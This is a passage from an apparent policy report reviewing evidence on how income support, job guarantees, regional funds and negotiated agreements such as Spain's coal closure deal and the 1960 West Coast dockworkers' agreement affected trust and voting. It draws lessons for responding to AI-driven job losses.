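The New Deal seems to have done more than create gratitude to Roosevelt. If gratitude explained its effects, farm support should have had a larger effect in counties that voted heavily for him in 1940, but Caprettini and Voth found no such pattern. The 1940 vote accounted for at most 2% of the link between farm support and patriotism, and at most 11% of the link between all grants and volunteering. This is the best evidence so far that a programme can build diffuse support, although a man who fights for the United States after an attack does not necessarily trust its regulators.

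In Uruguay, the effect was more partisan. After a severe economic crisis, a left-wing coalition took office in March 2005 and started PANES, an emergency plan that reached nearly a tenth of households. It paid about $70 a month, more than half of what the average applicant household reported earning beforehand. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011) report in *Government Transfers and Political Support* that recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than other applicants to prefer the new government to the previous one.

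The design makes it unlikely that the government had chosen its own supporters. Officials scored each household on characteristics such as education, housing and possessions, and only households below a cut-off qualified. Researchers wrote the formula after the interviews, so nobody could have tailored their answers to it. Manacorda and colleagues compared 1,942 households just above and just below the cut-off, which were otherwise very similar.

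The effect outlasted the payments. PANES ended in December 2007, and households on both sides of the cut-off were equally likely to qualify for the program that replaced it. In early 2008, former recipients no longer had higher incomes than the others, but their support for the government was still 8 to 12 points higher.

Manacorda and colleagues explain this with a model in which people learn from what they receive how much a government cares about people like them. Suppose every household first expects about $45 a month and gives this guess half as much weight as a year of experience. After a year, a household that received $70 expects

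(0.5 × 44.75 + 70) / 1.5 ≈ $62

and one that received nothing expects

(0.5 × 44.75 + 0) / 1.5 ≈ $15.

If both then receive the same amount for another year, the gap between their expectations shrinks from $47 to $28 (70 / 2.5). The researchers used the model to predict that 74.4% of former recipients would prefer the government in 2008, and 74.6% did. They acknowledge that slowly fading gratitude would also fit the data.

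If the model is right, people judge later help partly by what they received at first, so the first response to AI layoffs matters most. Haugsgjerd and Kumlin's Norwegian study also suggests that the first response matters most.

In the Uruguayan survey, recipients had about 19 points more confidence in the ministry that ran the programme, on a scale from 0 to 100, and about 9 points more in the president. Their confidence in parliament, local councils and the agency that paid out the money was only slightly higher, and none of these three differences was statistically significant. Recipients seem to have credited those who decided to help them, rather than government in general. A generous programme run by a labour ministry would therefore probably do little for trust in an AI safety institute. If the money came from a wealth fund like the one OpenAI has proposed, some of the credit might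 go to the company.

The American evidence on help for displaced workers is about votes. Trade Adjustment Assistance offers training and income support to workers whose jobs the Labor Department certifies as lost to foreign competition. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit 2011) combined eight years of data on these job losses with presidential election results. The president's party lost more votes over local layoffs when foreign competition had caused them, especially when companies had moved the work abroad. This supports the theory that blame affects how voters respond to job loss.

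Between 2000 and 2004, the president's party lost fewer votes over trade-related layoffs in areas where the government had certified more of the affected workers for help. But certification was not random, and areas with active unions or efficient local offices may win more certifications and also vote differently for other reasons. The vote results also don't show whether the workers trusted Congress or the Labor Department more.

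### Money, conditions or work

Programmes that replace only some of what a lost job provided can show which parts matter for trust.

In the Finnish trial, Kela, the national social insurance institution, randomly chose 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 and paid them €560 a month for two years. This was about as much as the basic unemployment benefit after tax, but recipients did not have to look for work and kept the money if they found a job. Olli Kangas and colleagues evaluated the trial and found that, on a scale from 0 to 10, recipients trusted other people and politicians about half a point more than unemployed people outside the trial did, and the courts about 0.3 points more.

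Half a point is more than Bauer's largest estimate of how much trust people lose when they become unemployed. If the result is right, it supports Giustozzi and Gangl's suggestion that checks by benefit offices add to the stigma of unemployment. In that case, a government could protect trust quite cheaply by treating displaced workers with less suspicion.

But the evidence is weak. Only about 31% of the recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, and people who were pleased with the trial may have been more willing to talk about it. Nobody had asked either group about trust beforehand. The interviews took place in the trial's last months, so they cannot show whether the difference lasted. The trial was also famous, and some recipients may have felt honoured to take part.

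In Marienthal, the village where Jahoda and colleagues studied mass unemployment in the 1930s, the Austrian employment service ran a job guarantee from October 2020 to March 2024. It guaranteed a job to every resident of the municipality who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Participants trained for about eight weeks and then took either a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or one in a new social enterprise, which did work such as gardening, carpentry and childcare. They could refuse without losing their benefits, but nobody did.

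Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose which member of each pair would start work four months earlier. In February 2021, when only the early group had started work, its members had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 in the other group. They also scored 0.11 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on an index of what Jahoda thought work provides, such as activity, contact with others and a sense of purpose. The difference came mainly from less financial strain and more recognition from others.

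Trust in other people was 0.04 higher in the early group on the same scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kasy and Lehner had expected no change in trust so soon, and they treat the lack of a clear change as a sign that participants were not just giving answers to please the interviewers. Only 42 people answered the question, so the result is weak evidence that work leaves trust unchanged. The true effect could be anywhere from about −0.13 to +0.21, and the trial could not have detected an effect as small as the one Friehe and Marcus found for losing a job. The trial's outcomes did not include trust in politicians or government.

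The trial also cannot fully separate the effects of work from those of money, since participants gained both. However, it shows that public jobs can restore some of what the people of Marienthal lost in the 1930s. When Kasy and Lehner surveyed participants again a year later, they still had most of their gains over similar unemployed people in other towns, though only about 30% of that comparison group responded.

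The guarantee also nearly ended long-term unemployment in the town without any clear rise in short-term unemployment. It raised the employment service's spending by 28%, and participants' incomes rose by as much as the extra spending. But many participants had been out of work for years before it began, and a programmer who has just lost a job to AI might not feel that a job in a municipal workshop restores their status.

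Governments can also pay firms to keep workers they do not currently need. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed much of Europe's economy, job retention schemes covered most of the wages for lost hours. *COVID-19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State* (Zola, Naumann and Marzec, 2025) compares people on these schemes with people who lost their jobs. In January 2020, July 2020 and January 2021, Germans in the study rated from 0 to 10 how far the state should be responsible for giving unemployed people a decent standard of living. The study did not measure trust.

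For each group, the table shows the rise in support minus the rise among people who worked throughout. An asterisk marks results that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Experience during the pandemic | Extra rise in support |
|---|---|
| Lost a job and still out of work | +0.96* |
| Lost a job and found work | +0.41 |
| On job retention and still on it | +0.40* |
| On job retention and back at work | +0.10 |

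People who lost their jobs and people on job retention schemes both worked less and lost income, but those on job retention, who kept their contracts, changed their views on welfare less. Zola and colleagues conclude that losing money is not the main reason job loss changes attitudes to welfare. In separate surveys in Germany, France, Italy and Great Britain, unemployed people were also more supportive of the unemployed than people with jobs were, while people on job retention did not differ clearly from people at work. The German estimate for lasting job loss is based on few people, only about 2% of the sample.

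Germans on a job retention scheme kept their contracts but became more worried about unemployment than those who worked throughout. Among those still on the scheme, the difference was 0.45 points on a five-point scale. If fear of unemployment is enough to damage trust, paying firms to keep workers might not fully protect trust. These schemes were also designed for work that would come back. If AI has taken over the work for good, a similar scheme would only delay layoffs, unless workers used the time to train for something else.

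### Support in a growing economy

Most of these programmes responded to a slump, and voters may judge the same help differently in the jobless boom that Andrew Hall describes. A relief job that someone was grateful for in 1935 might feel like an insult while the owners of AI companies are making fortunes.

During the New Deal, the link between relief and patriotism was about as strong in counties with high employment as in counties with low employment, and if anything slightly stronger where wages were higher. This is mildly reassuring, but all of these counties had been through the Depression, so comparing them cannot show how people would have reacted to relief during a boom.

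Uruguay comes closer because its government designed PANES in response to a crisis, but it paid out the money during a strong recovery. Incomes rose by about 25% in two years even among households just above the cut-off, which received no transfer, whereas an AI boom might not help such households. Recipients of PANES were still more likely to support the government. Manacorda and colleagues also warn that richer voters, whose taxes paid for the programme, may have turned against the government, which their survey of poor households could not detect. That problem would be larger if workers displaced by AI needed support for decades rather than two years, because taxpayers who resented the support would have more time to vote to end it.

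Trade assistance is the nearest precedent for compensating people who lose from a change that makes the country as a whole richer. It also shows how hard it is to limit help to people who lost their jobs for one particular reason. The Labor Department could check whether a factory's customers had switched to imports, but an employer who replaces clerks with software may just call it a reorganisation. Many workers would then apply for help and be officially told that AI had not taken their jobs. Paying everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, would avoid this but cost more.

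## Evaluations of regional agreements and worker participation

Income support and public jobs usually reach people individually, after they have lost their jobs. Some governments and unions have instead negotiated terms for a whole town or industry before the jobs disappeared. Spain did this in 2018, when it agreed to close its last coal mines, and the party that closed them gained votes in the mining towns.

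### Spain's agreement to close its coal mines

*How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) studies the agreement and the election that followed. Spanish coal mining directly employed fewer than 1,700 people by then, down from nearly 100,000 in the mid-twentieth century, according to the paper's appendix. The mines depended on subsidies that the European Union was pressing Spain to end.

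The new Socialist government could have blamed the EU and let the mines fail. Instead its minister for ecological transition, Teresa Ribera, spent six weeks negotiating with mining companies, unions and provincial governments. In October 2018 they agreed to close 28 mines in Asturias, León and Teruel by the end of 2019, on these terms:

- Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early.
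- Younger miners would receive €10,000, 35 days' pay for every year of service, and retraining for green industries.
- Mining municipalities would receive money for new businesses, economic development and restoring the land.

The government committed €250 million for 2019–2027. That is about €150,000 for each of the 1,677 miners and subcontractors who stood to lose their jobs, although part of the money was for the towns. Union and business negotiators told the researchers that they had wanted the mines to close later, but respected Ribera for being open about the date. An official said the government was trying "to win the trust of the actors by honesty".

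Bolet and colleagues compared the Socialist vote in 108 mining municipalities with the vote in 416 others in the same three provinces. The vote had moved in parallel in the two groups from 2008 to 2016, but in the April 2019 general election, which the Socialists won, it rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities. Allowing for sampling error, the extra gain could be from about half a point to three points. Even a small gain is surprising, because governing parties usually lose votes where jobs disappear. Stephanie Rickard, whose research Bolet and colleagues cite, found that governing parties lost 1.6 points in Spanish municipalities where a company had moved work abroad.

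The payments to miners do not seem to explain the Socialists' gain, which was no larger in municipalities with more miners. The gain was larger in Asturias, where more miners belonged to a union. The unions had held local meetings to explain the deal, and coal union representatives endorsed the Socialists shortly before the vote. Bolet and colleagues infer that the unions persuaded the wider community. The comparison is a weak test of this, because Asturias may have differed from the other two provinces in many ways.

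The study measured votes rather than trust, and most of the money had been promised but not yet delivered when people voted. East Germans also voted on the basis of promises in 1990, and many later felt betrayed. A survey of the mining towns in 2027, when the funding ends, would better test whether the agreement built lasting support.

Bolet and colleagues think regional agreements are easier to reach when an industry is already failing, because companies and unions then have little to gain by refusing. Firms that replace workers with AI, by contrast, may be thriving and can do it without asking anyone, so a government would have to give them a reason to negotiate.

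### European money for poorer regions

The European Union has paid for regional development on a much larger scale. Its main programme supports regions whose output per person is below 75% of the EU average. In *Paying Off Populism*, Gold and Lehr (2025) estimated how the money affects votes by comparing regions on either side of this threshold, as Manacorda and colleagues did with households in Uruguay. Some regions above the threshold also qualified, such as thinly populated ones in Sweden and Finland, so Gold and Lehr used the threshold to predict which regions received support.

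The main comparison covers the European Parliament elections of 2004, 2009 and 2019 in districts whose regions were within 15 points of the qualifying line. Financial support lowered the far-right vote by about 2.8 percentage points, from an average of 13.4%, or by about 2 points when England is excluded. It had no clear effect on the far-left vote. Qualifying brought a region about €500 more per person over seven years, or roughly €70 a year.

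The EU's 2004 enlargement provided a second test. When poorer countries joined, the EU average fell, and some western regions rose above the 75% line without becoming richer. By 2009, the far-right vote had grown 1.0–1.2 points more in the regions that lost support as a result than in those that kept it. By 2014, the difference was 1.7–1.9 points. Withdrawing support therefore seems to increase far-right voting, which is a reason not to start a programme for AI-affected regions that will end after one parliament.

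Gold and Lehr also measured trust, using the EU's Eurobarometer surveys. The table shows how support changed the share of people who trusted each institution, in percentage points. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Trust in | People who left education before 21 | People who stayed until 21 or later |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | +5.4* | −0.8 |
| European Commission | +4.0 | +4.2 |
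| European Parliament | +4.7 | +0.8 |
| National government | +4.3* | +0.9 |

People in supported regions were no more optimistic about the economy or jobs. Gold and Lehr conclude that the money reduced far-right voting by restoring trust in the political system, not by raising economic hopes. That is plausible, though they did not test whether the people whose trust rose were the ones who changed their votes. If they are right, a government can win back some trust before it repairs the local economy.

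Other studies disagree about the effect. *Populist Voting*, by Albanese, Barone and de Blasio, compared Italian municipalities on either side of the border between regions that received more and less EU money, and found that the money cut the populist vote in 2013 by about 9% of its average. But a study of Wales and south-west England, which Gold and Lehr review, found that EU funds had no average effect on the 2016 Brexit vote and reduced hostility to the EU only where they had led to more jobs.

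An AI programme could not simply copy the 75% rule, because many of the American places most exposed to AI are too rich to qualify. In Gold and Lehr's data, support also had no effect on the far-right vote in fairly prosperous districts that received it only because their neighbours were poor. Trust rose mainly among people with less education, whereas language models threaten many graduates' jobs. The European evidence would apply better to a poorer town that lost its call centres.

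### The bargain on the American docks

The closest precedent for a negotiated response to AI may be a 1960 agreement between West Coast dockworkers and their employers. As with AI, machines were about to let fewer people do more work in a growing industry.

The workers belonged to the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges. Its rules preserved jobs by limiting how fast workers could move cargo. A sling could lift no more than 2,100 pounds, and eight men customarily worked in each hold. Dockworkers often had to unpack and repack loads that had arrived on pallets. In *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, Keesling (1979) explains that the union's leaders saw trucks and railways taking coastal cargo and feared that the government might impose a worse settlement. In 1957 they decided to give up the rules while they could still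 get something in return.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to introduce labour-saving machines, change working methods and stop hiring "unnecessary men", provided that they did not speed up the individual's work or make it unsafe. Dockworkers had to keep working while arbitrators settled any dispute.

In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a jointly run fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund guaranteed dockworkers a minimum number of paid hours a week if the new methods reduced their work, but not if trade declined. It also paid for early retirement and for death and disability benefits. Employers could not lay off fully registered workers because of higher productivity, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977).

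The agreement was a binding contract, so dockworkers could rely on the employers' payments. If they stopped work in breach of it, the payments fell by up to $13,650 a day.

The deal held through the 1960s, partly through luck. Cargo for the Vietnam War, and later a boom in imports from Asia, kept union members employed, according to the Journal of Commerce's *East is West, West is East*. Keesling's figures show that dockworkers moved 40% more tons per hour in 1966 than in 1960, but worked 12% more hours because cargo volume grew even faster. Restrictions on recruitment also let the workforce shrink gradually. The number of ILWU dockworkers, clerks and foremen on the coast fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975.

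### Why the dockworkers went on strike in 1971

According to Keesling, the 1966 renewal of the agreement removed the pay guarantee. Employers put $34.5 million into the fund over the next five years, but much of it was meant to persuade older men to leave, including $13,000 for each man who retired at 62 or later after 25 years of work. Then shipping containers arrived in large numbers. Hours worked fell from 26.7 million in 1966 to 19.7 million in 1970, and the workers who stayed no longer had a guarantee to make up for the lost hours.

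Employers had meanwhile gained far more than they paid into the fund. In 1970 dockworkers moved about 2.4 times as many tons per hour as in 1960. At the 1960 pace, the 1970 cargo would have taken about 47 million hours, 27.5 million more than it did. At the 1970 labour cost of $6.94 an hour, the hours saved were worth about $190 million. The fund received $6.9 million a year, less than 4% of that. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because employers also had to pay for cranes and containers, and labour cost per hour had risen by 68%. But the imbalance helps explain why the union wanted a better deal.

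On 1 July 1971 about 15,000 dockworkers began the first coast-wide strike in 23 years. Four issues divided the two sides:

- **Containers.** The union wanted its members to pack and unpack them, but warehouse workers from another union, the Teamsters, were doing much of this work.
- **Guaranteed pay.** The union asked for 40 hours a week for fully registered workers and 35 for probationary ones, while employers offered 35 hours to the first group only, according to a timeline from the Pacific Maritime Association (2025).
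- **"Steady men".** Since 1934 the union's hiring halls had shared out the work by sending those who had worked least to the next job. FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* describes how employers undermined this by keeping skilled workers on permanently.
- **Wages.** By the end, the two sides were only ten cents an hour apart on the second year's rate.

The strike closed the ports for a total of 134 days, interrupted by a court order that forced people back to work. The settlement of February 1972 guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered workers and 18 to probationary ones. It also made employers pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that outsiders packed near a port.

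Public authorities then undid part of the agreement. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a federal board that controlled wages cut the first-year raise from 72 cents an hour to 42, and a federal judge ruled the container tax illegal after freight companies complained. Authorities could also undo part of an agreement between a union and an employer that uses AI if it put costs on other firms, unless a legislature had approved it.

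Some critics think the 1960 agreement was a mistake from the start. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* calls it a submission to faster work that divided the workforce into new ranks. Its guarantees covered only workers already fully registered in 1960. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* says the negotiators looked after the dockworkers of the time but did not have all the answers for the future. An agreement about AI could likewise protect current employees but leave out graduates whom firms no longer hire.

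These sources show that workers can accept machines for a decade when an enforceable contract gives them a share of the gains, and that their acceptance weakens when that share no longer matches what they lose. The sources record contracts, working hours and strikes, so they cannot show how the bargain affected trust.

### Does being heard build trust?

Dockworkers and Spanish miners gained both money and a say, so neither case shows how much the say mattered. Research on fair procedure tries to separate the two. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the social psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. Residents who thought officials had treated them fairly were more likely to see the police and courts as legitimate, and perceived fairness mattered more than whether they got the result they wanted. They judged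 fairness by whether they could tell their side and whether officials seemed neutral and respectful.

For *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (2000), Allan Lind and colleagues interviewed 996 people who had recently been fired or laid off. How fairly people felt their employer had treated them when they lost their jobs was among the strongest predictors of whether they took legal action. This suggests that employers can make layoffs less bitter without paying more, though the evidence concerns anger at the employer, not at the government.

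Much of this research is correlational, and people who already trust an institution may remember its treatment of them as fairer. In a 2017 review of research on policing, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that nobody had yet established that fairer treatment causes people to obey the law more.

*Participatory Practices at Work Change Attitudes and Behavior toward Societal Authority and Justice* (Sherry Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, 2020) describes a randomised trial of worker participation in 97 work groups, with 1,924 workers in all, at a Chinese factory and an American university. In some groups, the supervisor stepped aside for 20 minutes once a week for six weeks while workers discussed problems, ideas and goals. The other groups kept their usual meetings.

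A month later, workers from the participatory meetings were less authoritarian and more willing to take part in political, social and family decisions. They were also more critical of authority and more doubtful that society is just. So participation at work can change people's views of institutions unrelated to the meetings, but not necessarily in the direction an overseer would like. If workers who gain a say over AI become more sceptical of officials, polls would show lower trust, even though these workers may be better at holding regulators to account.

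Public deliberation may have more limited effects. Shelley Boulianne's *Building Faith in Democracy* (2019) studied an event where citizens learned about and discussed a policy issue. Participants came to trust the government more on that issue, but not in general. A citizens' panel on testing AI models might therefore raise its members' trust in the testing without reducing their anger about layoffs. A panel of 100 people also cannot noticeably change a country's average trust unless others hear about it and believe that its members were people like them.

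### What an AI overseer could copy

A specialist body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could copy the procedures used in these cases but provide few of the benefits, because it has no power over layoffs and no money for regions.

| Measure | Could an AI safety institute do it? | Who else would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Explain decisions openly and answer objections | Yes, except where details would help attackers | Nobody |
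| Hold citizens' panels on testing and acceptable risk | Yes | Ministers, if the panel's advice is to count |
| Warn which kinds of work new models can do | Partly, since its tests already measure some abilities | Labour ministries and AI companies |
| Guarantee pay or early retirement | No | Employers and unions, or a legislature |
| Fund affected regions | No | A legislature |
| Limit how fast firms replace workers | No | A legislature, or employers and unions |

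The institute would need to be clear about this division. If it invited workers to a hearing about jobs and then told them that jobs were outside its remit, they would have reason to feel cheated. Giustozzi and Gangl suggest that people who expected help may lose more trust when it does not come. A hearing on safety should therefore be about safety, with a labour ministry present to answer questions outside the institute's remit.

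An institute that stayed silent about jobs would risk appearing not to care. As a modest compromise, it could publish what its tests imply for work, which would give unions and governments time to negotiate, as the dockworkers' leaders had in the three years before 1960. But the forecasts might be wrong, and predicting mass layoffs would add to fears that are already widespread.

The harder problem is finding people who can negotiate for workers. The docks had one main union and one employers' association, and Spain's mining unions could speak for nearly everyone the closures affected. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Few programmers or translators do, and job applicants have no union. Some organised workers have already won limits on AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters obtained a contract that bars studios from requiring them to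 use AI.

Governments could help by giving unorganised workers a formal say, for example through elected councils in each industry. Governments would also have to decide which companies these workers negotiate with. The firm that replaces its clerks controls the layoffs, while the AI company that supplies the software may earn much of the profit. An agreement with only one of them would leave out either the layoffs or part of the profit.

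The dockworkers had a pay guarantee while work was plentiful and lost it just before their hours collapsed. Negotiators on AI could avoid this timing problem by tying payments to the hours of work in an occupation, with no fixed end date. Such payments could also reach displaced people who have stopped looking for work.
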